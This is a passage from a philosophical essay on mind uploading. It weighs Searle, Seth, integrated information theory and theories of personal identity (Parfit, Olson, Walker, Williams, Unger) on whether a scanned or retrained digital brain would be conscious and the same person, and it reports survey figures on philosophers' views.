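Searle first points out that this is an odd thing for supporters of artificial intelligence to say, because they had hoped to explain the mind without studying the brain. He then replaces the computer with a huge system of water pipes, operated by a man who speaks only English. Each connection in the pipes corresponds to a synapse in the Chinese speaker's brain. When Chinese symbols arrive, the man looks up which valves to open and close, and after all the right "firings" the answer comes out at the far end. The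 man doesn't understand Chinese, and Searle thinks it absurd to suppose that the pipes do, either alone or together with the man. The system reproduces the formal pattern of the firing but not the brain's causal powers, which he thinks produce understanding.

The man's ignorance of Chinese is weaker evidence than Searle suggests, because in opening the valves he does the work that chemistry and electricity do in a real brain, and nobody expects those to understand Chinese. The remaining argument is the intuition that such a system of pipes couldn't understand anything. That intuition may come from picturing something much too small, and it is hard to have reliable intuitions about a machine of the required size. With one valve for each of 170 trillion synapses, a man who turned one valve a second would need more than five million years to turn each of them once.

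Searle further replies that the man could in principle memorise the pipes and carry out all the firings in his imagination. Everything would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This shows that the English speaker doesn't understand it, but a functionalist would say that the calculations give rise to a second mind, which does understand it and has no way of letting the first mind know. Searle finds this incredible, but his thought experiment doesn't rule it out.

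Searle's other main point is that simulation is not duplication. A computer simulation of a fire burns nothing down, and a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. He expects understanding to depend on the brain's biochemistry, just as lactation and photosynthesis depend on theirs. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2014) makes a similar argument against Chalmers's case for uploading, arguing that a program can model every step of photosynthesis without producing any sugar.

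Simulating some things does produce them, however. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* notes that a simulated calculator really adds, and that someone can really play the game on a simulated Atari console. Seth agrees that a simulation of a computation is a computation. The rainstorm example illustrates that simulating something doesn't usually produce it, but it doesn't settle whether consciousness is more like rain or more like addition. Seth also points out that the reply that a simulated person would feel wet in simulated rain assumes that a simulated person can feel something, which is the point in dispute.

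Searle allows that Martians made of different materials from us might have minds, and that an artificial nervous system sufficiently like ours would have one. He considers it an empirical question which materials can produce a mind, like whether something other than chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. We can test for photosynthesis because we know what it produces, but Searle never identifies the brain's special causal powers, so his account offers no way to check whether a device has them.

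### Life and metabolism

Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, tries to identify the property that a simulated brain lacks. He uses "biological naturalism" for the claim that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them, and he doesn't assume that life must be carbon-based.

Seth starts from predictive processing, a theory of perception in which the brain keeps guessing what is causing the signals from its senses. It compares the signals it expects with the ones it gets, and uses the difference to correct the guess. He thinks a person experiences the content of the brain's current best guess.

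The brain also predicts conditions inside the body, such as temperature and blood pressure, mainly to control them. If it predicts a normal temperature but receives signals that the body is cold, it can remove the error by making the person shiver or put on a coat. Seth suggests that emotions and moods are how this regulation feels from within. That would explain why they feel good or bad, whereas visual experience mostly presents objects at a distance. He thinks prediction may have originally evolved for regulation.

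Seth then argues that regulation extends to single cells. A neuron has to keep itself alive, and he cites research suggesting that some of its spikes help prevent a build-up of damaging chemicals. A spike could therefore both signal to other neurons and help keep the cell alive. Living cells also constantly rebuild their own parts and the membrane around them, which biologists call autopoiesis. Computers do not produce themselves in this way.

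Seth uses the free energy principle, a mathematical account of how things continue to exist, to connect the cell's self-maintenance with the brain's predictions. To survive, a living thing must stay within a small fraction of its possible states. Under certain assumptions, this can be described as keeping a quantity called free energy low, which amounts to keeping prediction errors small. Seth proposes that the free energy in metabolism and the free energy in perception may in some physical sense be the same. If so, a computer that runs the brain's equations has the predictions only in abstract form, without the process of staying alive that they belong to.

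The argument depends most on this last step, which is also the least secure. Seth acknowledges that researchers still dispute both the principle's larger claims and what the equivalence means. The earlier steps make it plausible that we feel hunger and fear *because* we are living things that can die. It doesn't follow that something that cannot die feels nothing, since a capacity that evolved for one purpose may still work without that purpose.

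Seth also observes that every conscious thing we know of is alive. But the ones we are surest about also have highly organised nervous systems, so we can't tell from them whether life or organisation matters. The scanned copy would have the organisation without being alive, but given Block's point about mimicry, we couldn't settle the question by asking the copy whether it was conscious.

Some of the biological details that Seth discusses are a bigger problem for gradual replacement than for simulation. Nitric oxide, for example, carries signals between neurons by diffusing through cell membranes. A silicon neuron in a living head would have to detect it at an impossibly large number of places. A simulation avoids this problem in principle, because it can calculate how the gas spreads. Anyone who doubts on biological grounds that a simulated brain is a brain therefore needs Searle's objection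 that calculating a process is different from the process happening.

Seth says his case is not conclusive and may be entirely wrong. He also describes a weaker version, in which consciousness depends on functional properties that only some materials can provide, such as electromagnetic fields or very precise timing. On this version, a suitable machine might be conscious, but a program on an ordinary computer probably would not be.

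In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, Kleiner calls the view indispensable for a balanced science of AI consciousness, but argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. Another commentary, *Diverse Intelligence*, points to hybrids of evolved and engineered material and to the surprising abilities of very simple systems, and concludes that we are very unlikely to find convincing limits on what consciousness can be made of. Both commentaries count against the word "only" in Seth's claim. But Kleiner's point doesn't show that a copy on an ordinary computer would be conscious, because although a machine could have the relevant properties without being alive, someone would have to build it to have them.

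Wang (2026), in *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation*, makes a similar argument about uploading. Ordinary software is "immortal" because it runs identically on any suitable machine and outlasts each of them. A mortal computation depends on the quirks of one particular piece of hardware and ends when that hardware does. Wang, a philosopher at Sun Yat-sen University, argues that the brain's computations are mortal. They constantly use energy, they have adapted to one body's peculiarities over a lifetime, and they decay. He finds parallels in consciousness, which fades when the brain's energy use drops under deep anaesthesia and always belongs to a particular subject.

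Wang concludes that uploading faces a dilemma. If the upload isn't conscious, there is no point in its survival. If it is conscious, it must be a mortal computation on its own hardware, so its consciousness is its own and not the original person's. Wang's parallels are suggestive, but they don't establish that the hardware's quirks make an experience belong to a particular person. Two physically identical people could each have their own experiences simply because they are separate systems.

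### What integrated information measures

Integrated information theory also denies that a brain simulation on an ordinary computer is conscious. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI*, the theory makes consciousness depend on properties that are neither computational nor distinctively biological. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed it in 2004 (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*).

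Integrated information theory (IIT) starts from features that its supporters think every experience has, whereas most theories of consciousness start from the brain. Its supporters then work out what a physical system would have to be like to account for those features. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues set out the current version, IIT 4.0, in 2023. One of the features is unity. Someone who sees a red ball has a single experience, not separate experiences of red and of a ball. In the theory, the physical counterpart of this unity is a set of parts that affect one another so much that dividing the set would always lose something. The theory's central quantity, Φ ("phi"), measures how much would be lost.

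A simplified calculation with two units, A and B, shows the idea. Each unit is either on or off, and at every step it copies the state the other has just been in. Anyone who knows the present state of the pair can predict the next state of both units with certainty, which is two bits of information. If the connection from A to B is cut and replaced with coin tosses, A's next state is still predictable but B's is not, so one bit is lost. Cutting the connection from B to A also loses one bit. Every possible cut loses at least one bit, so the pair is integrated.

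If each unit copies only itself, the present state still predicts the next one perfectly. But Φ is zero, because the units never affect each other and cutting the pair in two loses nothing. Φ is also zero if A affects B but B never affects A, because blocking influence from B to A changes nothing. For the same reason, a system in which signals travel only forwards, with no loops, always has zero Φ. The full theory uses a more elaborate measure, which counts what a state implies about the past as well as the future.

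Parts can belong to many overlapping groups, so under the theory a group is conscious only if it is more integrated than any group that overlaps with it. Supporters say the theory explains why people who lose their cerebellum remain conscious, even though it contains about four-fifths of the brain's neurons. Its circuits work largely in parallel, with few connections between them, so they would have low Φ.

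### A small system and the computer that simulates it

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, apply the theory to simulation. They compare pairs of systems made of simple on–off units. In each pair, one is a basic computer that stores a program and uses it to simulate the other exactly. The two are functionally equivalent but, by the theory's measures, not equivalent in experience.

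Simulating A and B, the two units that copy each other, shows why. The computer has a memory cell for the state of A, another for the state of B, and a stored program with the rule that each takes the other's last value. It also has a processor and a clock. On one tick, the processor reads B's value and saves it. On later ticks, it reads A's value, writes it into B's cell, and writes the saved value into A's cell. After several ticks, the two cells hold what the real A and B would hold after one step.

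In the original pair, A and B act on each other. In the computer, the memory cells that represent A and B do not act on each other directly. Each sends its value along a shared route to the processor, which would handle any other numbers the same way. If a programmer changes the rule so that A and B no longer affect each other, the simulated system becomes quite different, but the computer's circuits and their connections stay the same. The theory applies to those physical circuits, not to the pattern that a programmer reads into the cells.

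Findlay and colleagues therefore find that their result doesn't depend on what the simulated system does. They conclude that a computer could simulate a person's behaviour, possibly even by simulating each neuron, without having the person's experience. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), this theory implies that an ordinary computer would probably be a collection of many small parts with no meaningful causal structure as a whole, whatever software it runs.

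But the theory treats a silicon brain differently if its physical layout resembles the brain's. An engineer could build a separate circuit for each neuron and a physical connection for each synapse. According to *The Problem with Phi* (Cerullo, 2015), Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch have said that such a device would be conscious if its connections and activity were similar to the brain's. Some chips described as "neuromorphic", meaning brain-like, do not have this layout. They save space by using one circuit for many neurons in turn, which makes them more like an ordinary computer.

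One scan could therefore yield a conscious copy on one machine and an unconscious copy on another. If an engineer moved the conscious copy from the brain-like machine to the ordinary one mid-conversation, it would stop having experiences but keep talking. This is the extreme form of the mismatch between experience and judgement that Chalmers finds implausible in Joe. Supporters of integrated information theory accept it because they hold that consciousness depends on what a system is, not what it does.

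### Objections to the theory

The best-known objection, which Adrien Doerig and colleagues named the unfolding argument in 2019, relies on the fact that systems without loops have zero Φ. A network with loops can be "unfolded" into one without them by making a new copy of its units for each time step. A and B at the first step send their signals to a second A and B, which send theirs to a third pair, and so on. The unfolded network gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs, for as many steps as there are copies. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) had already noted that such a feed-forward equivalent has no integrated information.

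Unfolding a whole brain over an eighty-year life, at one step per millisecond, would take about 2.5 trillion copies of the brain. But the objection concerns evidence and does not require anyone to build the unfolded network. Researchers learn what people experience from what they say and do. The original and unfolded networks produce the same speech and behaviour, so no experiment that relies on these could show that one is conscious and the other is not. Doerig and colleagues conclude that the theory is either false or beyond scientific testing.

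A supporter can answer that researchers can test the theory on human brains, where people's reports are trustworthy, instead of on unfolded networks. If it succeeds, they can then apply it to stranger systems, which is how scientists extend most theories to cases they can't observe. However, the theory's conclusion about the scanned copy would then be only as reliable as its record with human brains.

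The unfolding argument is also awkward for some functionalists. An unfolded network matches the original's inputs and outputs but has different parts and connections, so it is not one of Chalmers's isomorphs, and his principle does not imply that it is conscious. Anyone who thinks a system's internal organisation matters, and not just its behaviour, has to draw distinctions that reports alone cannot confirm.

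Integrated information theory's record with human brains is mixed. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, published by the Cogitate Consortium in *Nature* in 2025, reports an experiment for which supporters of both theories had agreed in advance which results would count against them. The researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people who looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols for between half a second and one and a half seconds. Integrated information theory predicted that areas towards the back of the brain would represent an image for as long as the person saw it, and would stay in synchrony throughout. The researchers found activity there that lasted as long as the image, but not the sustained synchrony. Global neuronal workspace theory, on which an experience becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts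 it widely, also did badly, because the burst of activity it predicted when the image disappeared was generally absent.

These results weaken the theory's claims about where and how consciousness arises in the brain. They are only indirectly relevant to computers, because the experiment did not measure Φ, which nobody can calculate for a whole brain. A researcher could reject the prediction about synchrony and still accept the theory's mathematics.

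Other critics object to what the theory counts as conscious. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014 that a large enough grid of simple logic gates could have more integrated information than a human brain while doing nothing that anyone would call intelligent. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. *AI and Consciousness* similarly describes the theory as potentially very liberal about machines, because engineers could design systems with as much consciousness as they liked. Cerullo welcomes the attempt to measure consciousness precisely but thinks it fails. The grid seems a better reason to doubt the theory than what it implies about computers, because people have no settled opinion about simulated brains, but very few believe that a grid of idle gates has a richer inner life than they do.

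### Scrambling the copy and scrambling a living brain

If the scanned copy never was a human brain, randomising its weights cannot stop it from being one. On the organ view, the engineer starts with a model of a brain and ends with a different model. On Searle's and Seth's views, there was also no experience to lose. Randomising would destroy a detailed record of somebody's memories, and retraining would replace it with other contents. A simulated childhood would not make the copy a human brain, because it would still lack living tissue or the powers that go with it, which training cannot supply.

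The same procedure would have a different result in a living brain. If a drug reset every synapse in a patient's brain to a random strength without killing any cells, the patient would need a ventilator, because the circuits that control breathing would no longer work. But the organ would have the same cells and genes, and it would have grown in the same body. By the standards of living tissue and evolved function, it would still be a human brain. Only someone who applied Aristotle's test strictly would call it a brain in name only, at least until it learned to do something again.

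To a biological naturalist, it also matters that the cells in the patient's brain still maintain themselves, which the computer never did. That doesn't make the brain conscious, since Seth holds only that life is necessary for consciousness. The scrambled brain might have no experience until its activity became organised again.

According to integrated information theory, the effect of randomising and retraining the weights depends on the machine. In an ordinary computer, the weights are numbers in memory. Changing them leaves the connections between the physical circuits as they were, so neither randomising nor retraining them would make much difference to the machine's Φ. In a brain-like machine with a physical connection for each synapse, the weights are part of how the circuits affect one another. Scrambling them could reduce the machine's integration or break it into separate pieces,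 and retraining could produce a new integrated whole with different experiences.

Wang's account could favour the retrained network over the scanned copy. The copy's weights come from another brain and were not shaped by the machine that runs them. If an engineer trained the network from random values on analogue hardware, which has small irregularities in every circuit, the weights would come to depend on that machine's irregularities, as a person's synapses depend on that person's body. The network would then meet one of Wang's conditions for consciousness that the copy fails. It would also be harder to duplicate, because the same weights would work less well on any other machine.

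## The view that the person lies in what the brain has learned

Even if functionalists are right about consciousness and the scanned copy has exactly the experience the original would have had, it could still be a different person. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin has the same organisation and therefore, by Chalmers's own principle, the same kind of experience. But if someone killed Chalmers, he would be dead even though the twin was still alive, so having the same organisation is not enough to make someone the same person.

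A popular answer is that a person goes where their memories, intentions and character go. People learn most of these, and the digital brain stores them largely in its weights.

### From Locke to Parfit

John Locke described a person as a thinking being that can consider itself as itself at different times and places. He held that someone is the same person as a past agent if they are conscious of having done what that agent did, which most readers have taken to mean remembering it. He imagined a prince's soul entering a cobbler's body with the prince's memories. Locke thought everyone would see that the person in the cobbler's body was the prince, accountable only for what the prince had done.

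In 1785 Thomas Reid found a flaw in the view that memory makes the person. In his example, a boy is flogged for robbing an orchard, captures an enemy flag as a young officer, and later becomes a general. The officer remembers the flogging. The general remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging. On this view, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, yet the general is not the boy, which is impossible.

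Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives the best-known answer to this problem. Parfit counts direct psychological connections, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or keeping a belief or trait. Two people at different times are *strongly connected* if they have at least half as many of these connections as nearly everyone has from one day to the next. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connections. The general has forgotten the flogging, but he is psychologically continuous with the boy because strong connections link each day of his life to the next.

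The scanned copy passes this test. It wakes with the original's memories, plans and temperament because the scan recorded the synapses that hold them. The retrained network fails as soon as its weights are randomised, because it then has no memories or intentions. A sleeping person isn't thinking about tomorrow's plans either, but their synapses still store those plans. Later training can give the network a rich psychology, but it cannot restore continuity with the original person.

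The chain breaks because the engineer erases everything at once. Suppose the engineer instead randomised a thousandth of the weights each night, and the network spent each day living its life and relearning what it had lost. After ten years, fewer than 3% of the weights would never have been randomised, yet each morning the network would be strongly connected to the network of the evening before. On Parfit's definition it would be continuous with the original, much as the general is with the boy. Chalmers considers people who enhance their minds until they have a wholly different cognitive design, and similarly thinks it reasonable to say that they survive if each stage is continuous enough with the last.

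### When both wake up

The standard objection to this view concerns copies. Chalmers supposes that a machine scanned Dave's brain yesterday without harming him, and that there are now two conscious beings, BioDave in the old body and DigiDave in a computer. It seems natural that BioDave should keep Dave's house and friends because he *is* Dave. If DigiDave is not Dave while BioDave lives, it is odd to suppose that DigiDave would have been Dave if the scanner had destroyed the brain.

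In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, Olson imagines an engineer loading one scan of a person into two computers. Each resulting person has the same claim to be the original, but they can't both be, because one thing cannot be two things. Defenders of psychological continuity usually reply that it preserves a person only if there is no branching. Olson points out that a harmless scan would then be fatal. If Martians scanned a philosopher from a distance in mid-sentence, he would cease to exist without anyone noticing, because two people would be continuous with him. Neither would be him, and there is nobody else for him to be.

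One could make an exception for the person who still has the old body, but then bodily continuity would matter only in cases the theory can't otherwise handle. Closest-continuer theories make this exception explicit. They identify a person with whichever later candidate is most closely related to them, so DigiDave is Dave only if BioDave is gone. Many people want to say this, but it makes who DigiDave is depend on what happens to a brain in another room.

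In a further puzzle about copies, Olson imagines that the British Wittgenstein Society has a scan of Wittgenstein's brain. It wants a replica to question about his work, but not the man himself, because he has suffered enough. The Austrian society wants the man himself, to attract visitors. The two societies seem to have no way of acting differently, yet if uploading can move a person, moving someone should differ from making a replica of them. Olson doesn't think these puzzles are the root of the problem, since they apply equally to a *Star Trek* teleporter that rebuilds the captain from new atoms.

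Parfit responds by giving up the assumption that identity is what matters. He imagines surgeons transplanting the two halves of his brain into two bodies, each of which wakes with his memories and character. He cannot be both people, and nothing makes him one of them rather than the other. But he would have survived if only one transplant had succeeded, so the success of both can hardly be as bad as death. He concludes that what matters is psychological connectedness and continuity, which he calls Relation R. He has this relation to both people, though he is identical to neither. On this view, a person about to be scanned could look forward to the copy's life without first settling whether the copy will be them.

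This view is more persuasive before the scan than after it. In one of Parfit's stories, a new scanner leaves him intact on Earth while his replica wakes on Mars. He then learns that the scanner has damaged his heart and that he will die within days. Parfit holds that dying while the replica lives on is about as good as ordinary survival. This fits his focus on psychological connections, since he loses only a few days of memories. But someone with a failing heart is likely to think that he is dying and that a man on Mars is not. Parfit has to treat that thought as a mistake, though he admitted that he found his own view hard to believe.

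Solé (2007), in *Consciousness, brains and the replica problem*, argues that any complete halt in brain activity permanently ends the original stream of consciousness. Switching on an inactive replica of a brain would produce a new consciousness. If the original brain had also stopped, no measurement could distinguish it from the replica, so Solé reasons that restarting the original must produce a new consciousness too. This would mean that people who recover from profound hypothermia after their brain activity has stopped have a new consciousness with somebody else's memories, as the scanned copy would. The argument fails because it assumes that whatever is true of one of two indistinguishable things is true of the other. They can still have different histories, as two identical coins do if only one has been in my pocket.

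### Persons as books

Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, accepts that the copy is not the same individual but argues that something else about the person survives. He distinguishes between types and tokens. If the word "the" occurs twenty times on a page, the page contains twenty tokens of one type. Burning Shakespeare's manuscript of *Hamlet* would destroy a token, but the play, which is the type, would survive in any faithful copy. Walker thinks that uploading likewise loses the token person but saves the type, and that it can still be worth doing.

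To show why, Walker imagines an offer from aliens. Tonight you will have a stroke that destroys many of your memories and dulls your intelligence. The aliens can't prevent it, but they can make a perfect replica of you with healthy arteries, on condition that only one of you lives. Most of the people Walker asked preferred that the replica live, though he reports that most would refuse to use a teleporter just to save a few weeks' travel. He suspects that this reluctance is partly fear of the unknown, so he also imagines scientists discovering that aliens have been replacing everyone's body with a replica every night, for our protection. Hardly anyone would conclude that they were born this morning and have no children. A forum post on the paper, *“Personal Identity and Uploading”, by Mark Walker*, likens this to Nick Bostrom's test for bias towards the status quo, which checks whether people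 would still object to a change if it were needed to keep things as they are.

Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, agrees that uploading could save only a type, and uses this to show how much a believer in uploading must accept. He compares uploading to faxing, in which one machine sends instructions and another prints a second sheet. Only information can be faxed or uploaded, so a person can be uploaded only if a person *is* information. People would then survive in any copy, as novels do and paintings do not. Goldwater takes no position on whether people are like that, but observes that they aren't according to the leading theories of personal identity. Even in Locke's story of the prince and the cobbler, the prince enters the cobbler's body because his soul moves there rather than being copied as information.

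Some advocates of uploading welcome this conclusion. *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, for instance, treats personal identity as a type, with no location in space.

The comparison with books has a weakness, because two copies of *Hamlet* still contain the same play after a century, whereas two copies of a person would have different memories within hours. If the type has to match exactly, no person lasts longer than a moment. If a rough match is enough, it is unclear how rough it can be, because a woman at seven probably has more in common with other seven-year-olds than with herself at seventy. The girl is connected to the old woman because one grew into the other, and that is a fact about a particular individual. Walker's distinction works well for the instant after a scan, but it is much less clear what it implies a year later.

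Randomising and retraining the network keeps its structure but replaces what it had learned, like keeping a book's paper and binding but scrambling the letters and printing another novel. Unless the new text happens to match the old one, the original novel is lost as a type, not only as a particular copy.

### The animal and its hardware

Olson is best known for defending animalism, the view that each of us is a human organism and exists for as long as that organism is alive. On this view, memory has nothing to do with survival. Animalists' main argument is that there is a human animal with a working brain where you are now, and it presumably thinks. If you were something other than that animal, there would be two thinkers there.

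On the animalist view, the copy is not the original, because a scan doesn't move the organism. An animalist will also say that a patient who takes the imaginary drug that randomises every synapse loses everything the brain has learned but still exists, provided a ventilator keeps the organism alive. Parfit gives the opposite answer in both cases.

Animalism conflicts with the strong intuition that you would still exist if surgeons removed the rest of your body and kept your brain working, so that your thoughts continued uninterrupted. That intuition supports the compromise that a person survives as long as their mental life continues in the same brain, or in whatever that brain has gradually become.

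Many people who hold a view of this kind would accept gradual replacement but refuse a scan. Chalmers is inclined to think people could survive a destructive scan too, but he is more confident about gradual replacement. Suppose a surgeon replaces 1% of Dave's brain with equivalent circuits each month. It is hard to believe that any one operation kills him, so after a hundred months the wholly artificial brain should still be his. If the whole replacement instead takes hours and he is awake throughout, his stream of consciousness continues unbroken from beginning to end.

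Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading over Scan-and-Copy*, reply that gradual replacement has no such advantage. They imagine an intermediate procedure in which artificial neurons replace all the living ones at once. To make the comparison fair, they assume that scan-and-copy builds the same artificial brain, atom for atom, instead of running a simulation. Instant replacement and scan-and-copy then differ only in how far each artificial neuron is from the original. Even in instant replacement that distance is some tens of microns, and it would be arbitrary to say that people survive a move of microns but not of metres. Instant and gradual replacement differ only in speed, and even gradual replacement is fast, since finishing in a hundred days means replacing 10,000 neurons every second. Because all three procedures end with the same object,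 Wiley and Koene think it simplest to give them the same verdict.

However, producing an identical object isn't enough to preserve the person. Chalmers's twin has the same molecular structure as Chalmers, but nobody infers that the twin is Chalmers. Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, argues that the speed of replacement affects whether ordinary things persist. A car survives if its parts are replaced over years, but a mechanic who replaces them all overnight has built another car. Weber explains this by *immanent causation*, in which a thing's own earlier state brings about its later state. On this account, new parts need time to become part of the car before they can help bring about its later states.

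Weber illustrates the point with an object of a hundred parts, in which a new part takes three units of time to become an old one. If someone replaces one part per unit, 97 of the parts are old at any later moment. Replacing five per unit leaves 85 old parts, and replacing ten leaves 70. If someone replaces all the parts at once, none are old, and the old object plays no part in causing the new one's state. Weber concludes that a person can reasonably expect to survive gradual replacement but not a scan.

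Weber's argument answers Wiley and Koene's charge that the difference in speed is arbitrary. But it needs the further premise that a person requires continuing hardware, which someone who cares only about Relation R will reject. The premise also doesn't support the claim that the retrained network is the same person. The same computer may run the network before and after the erasure, but Weber requires hardware that goes on supporting the person's mental life, and randomising the weights interrupts that support.

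### Losing everything and still being afraid

Bernard Williams gives the example that is hardest to reconcile with the view that erasing what a brain has learned ends the person. In "The Self and the Future" (1970), he describes one procedure in two ways.

In the exchange version, a machine extracts the information from the brains of two people, A and B, and puts each person's information into the other's brain. Before the exchange, the experimenter announces that one of the two bodies will later receive $100,000 and the other will be tortured, and asks A and B to choose selfishly which body gets which treatment. A asks for the money to go to B's body. Afterwards, the person in B's body remembers making that request and is delighted with the result. It seems clear that A and B have swapped bodies and that A chose wisely.

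In the other version, someone tells you that you will be tortured tomorrow, and you are frightened. He adds that you will have forgotten this conversation by then, but that hardly comforts you. Then he says that you will have forgotten everything, that your character will be different, and that you will have false memories of a life nobody has led. Finally he says that the false memories will instead match a real person's, because a machine will copy them from that person's brain. Williams finds no point at which fear would give way to relief. Each addition seems to be one more horrible thing that will happen to you before the pain begins. Yet the same things happen to A's body in the exchange version, and the main difference is that this version barely mentions the other person.

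Williams's list nearly describes the second thought experiment. Randomising the weights erases all memories and character, and retraining supplies new memories, which may be invented or may be a real person's. If the fear is reasonable, a scanned copy that hears about the procedure has reason to dread any pain the retrained network will feel.

Parfit thought Williams had shown less than he supposed. The changes form a spectrum, from replacing a few memories to replacing all of them, and the lack of an obvious point where the person stops being the same doesn't prove that the same person remains at the far end. The same reasoning, applied to a spectrum in which surgeons replace more and more of the body's cells, would equally prove that the body doesn't matter. Parfit concluded that in the middle of such spectra, the question "Will it be me?" has no answer beyond the facts about what changed.

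Another reason to be careful about applying Williams's story here is that his victim keeps a living brain and body, which the victim expects to hurt tomorrow. In the digital case only the wiring, the cell types and perhaps a rack of computers carry over, and an engineer could move the model to other computers during the erasure. Many people will feel less fear in this case. That suggests the fear in Williams's story depended on the body surviving, or perhaps only on the word "you", which the torturer uses throughout without showing that the person who will be hurt is still the same person.

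### Core and distinctive psychology

Peter Unger's *Identity, Consciousness, and Value* (1990) helps make sense of the fear. Unger distinguishes a person's *distinctive* psychology, which includes their particular memories, character, interests and beliefs, from their *core* psychology, the basic capacities that nearly all human beings share, such as the capacity to have experiences, reason in a simple way and form simple intentions. He holds that a person survives if the brain, or something physically continuous with it, goes on supporting the core. On this view, the victim of Williams's torturer would lose all their distinctive psychology and still be there to feel the pain. People with severe amnesia keep much more than the core, and their families rarely think of them as dead.

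Random weights would certainly remove the distinctive psychology. Their effect on the core depends on which weights the engineer randomises and how much of the core a person has to learn. If the engineer spares the inherited strengths, and these are enough for feeling and very simple aims, part of the core may survive, though simple reasoning seems less likely to. If the engineer randomises every synapse, no part of the network can still reason or intend. The network may be able to *acquire* those abilities, as a fertilised egg can, but that isn't what Unger means by having them.

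On Unger's view, whether the retrained network is the same person may depend on whether it is compared with the original person or with the scanned copy. He requires physical continuity, so neither the copy nor anything made from it is the original person. But if the copy is a person in its own right, and the erasure spares its core, the retrained network might be the same person as the copy. On Parfit's view, the copy has everything that mattered in the original, but the retrained network does not preserve what mattered in either.

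### Relearning one's own life

Parfit's and Walker's accounts become harder to apply if retraining returns the network to nearly its original state. In one hypothetical case, the engineer has a record of everything that ever reached the original's senses, randomises the weights, then plays back the whole record while the brain's own learning rules operate. Improbably, every weight ends up about as close to its old value as it would have been after an ordinary week of life. The network remembers a seventh birthday party, feels guilty about a brother and intends to ring the dentist. Nobody could tell it from the scanned copy by talking to it.

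Psychological continuity requires later mental states to depend on earlier ones. The network's memory of the party depends on the party. It doesn't clearly depend on the *original's* memory of the party, since the record captured what came in through the senses and not what the original made of it. The same events have shaped two minds separately, as one film can leave two viewers with the same images. Suppose the original once secretly forgave the brother and never showed it. Had the original privately decided the other way, the record would be no different, and neither would the network. (There is some dependence, because people's decisions affect where they go and what they look at, so a record of what someone saw contains traces of what they chose.)

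The engineer could instead train the network on recordings of the original's brain activity. The network would then depend on the original's private decisions again, because a different decision would have left a different recording. Chalmers discusses a similar case, reconstructive uploading, in which a future intelligence rebuilds a person from brain scans, videos, writings and other people's testimony. He writes that optimists will compare the result to Einstein waking from a long coma, and pessimists to a copy of Einstein. He expects most people to view it the same way they view ordinary uploading.

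Retraining seems able to restore the person if the network learns from recordings of the original brain. A scan is also a record, and training a network until it matches detailed recordings is a slow way of copying. Anyone who thinks the original person survives as the scanned copy should find it hard to deny that the retrained network is that person too. But the person's survival would then depend on the recordings. The erased model contributes only its architecture, so the engineer could have got the same result by training a model of another person's brain, if its architecture were similar enough. Even in this case, then, the person doesn't last through the randomising, and at best comes back afterwards.

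In "Knowing One's Own Mind" (1987), Donald Davidson imagines a replica with no causal connection to the original person. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson stands nearby. It breaks his body down into its elements and, by pure coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson denies that Swampman recognises the friends, because it has never met them. He also denies that it means anything by "house", because it never learned the word from houses, and he doubts that it has thoughts at all.

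The equivalent for a digital brain is a random draw of weights that happens to match the original's without any training. If each of the 170 trillion weights could take only sixteen values, the odds against a match would be a number with more than 200 trillion digits. By Chalmers's principle, such a network would have the same experience as the scanned copy. But Weber says in a footnote that a future person with no causal relation to him is not a contender for being him, however perfect the match. Most defenders of psychological continuity would agree, since no party caused the network's apparent memory of the party.

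Parfit is the exception. He argued that any cause of psychological continuity will do, just as a cure is equally good even if the treatment that produced it was unreliable. This is more convincing for cures than for memories, because being healthy doesn't depend on how one became healthy, but one can remember a party only if the memory came from the party.

Davidson's doubts about meaning don't apply to the network trained on the sensory record, because it learned "house" from recordings of real houses. But any memories it has come from a record of the person's life, as a biographer's knowledge does, rather than from the person's own earlier states. If a person's later states must come from their own earlier ones, there is a principled reason to accept the scanned copy and reject this network, even though the two have almost the same weights.

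### What people say about uploading

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, some of the roughly 1,800 participating professional philosophers received the question "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" (PhilPapers, *Survey questions*). *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports that roughly 54% accepted or leaned towards "death" and 27% "survival".

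In the same survey, opinion was much more even about a teleporter that rebuilds the traveller from new matter, with 40% choosing death and 35% survival. Unlike uploading, teleportation produces a living body, so some respondents who chose death for uploading probably doubted that an emulation would be conscious, and weren't judging whether it would be the same person.

Philosophers' answers also depend on their theory of personal identity. Chalmers reports that in the 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, 67% of those who held a psychological view thought of teleportation as survival and 22% as death. Among those who held a biological view, 12% thought of it as survival and 70% as death.

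People who work on preserving the dead for future revival are more hopeful. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, invited 46 of them to complete a questionnaire and asked what they thought of whole-brain emulation "as a revival option for yourself", assuming that someone did it as well as possible. Respondents with no interest in preservation for themselves answered on behalf of someone they knew who had signed up for it. Of the 22 who responded, 13 mostly or fully expected emulation to be genuine revival with continuity of experience and three leaned that way (73% in total). Four mostly or fully expected that it would not be and one leaned against (23%), while one was unsure. The group was very small, and its members had chosen this line of work.

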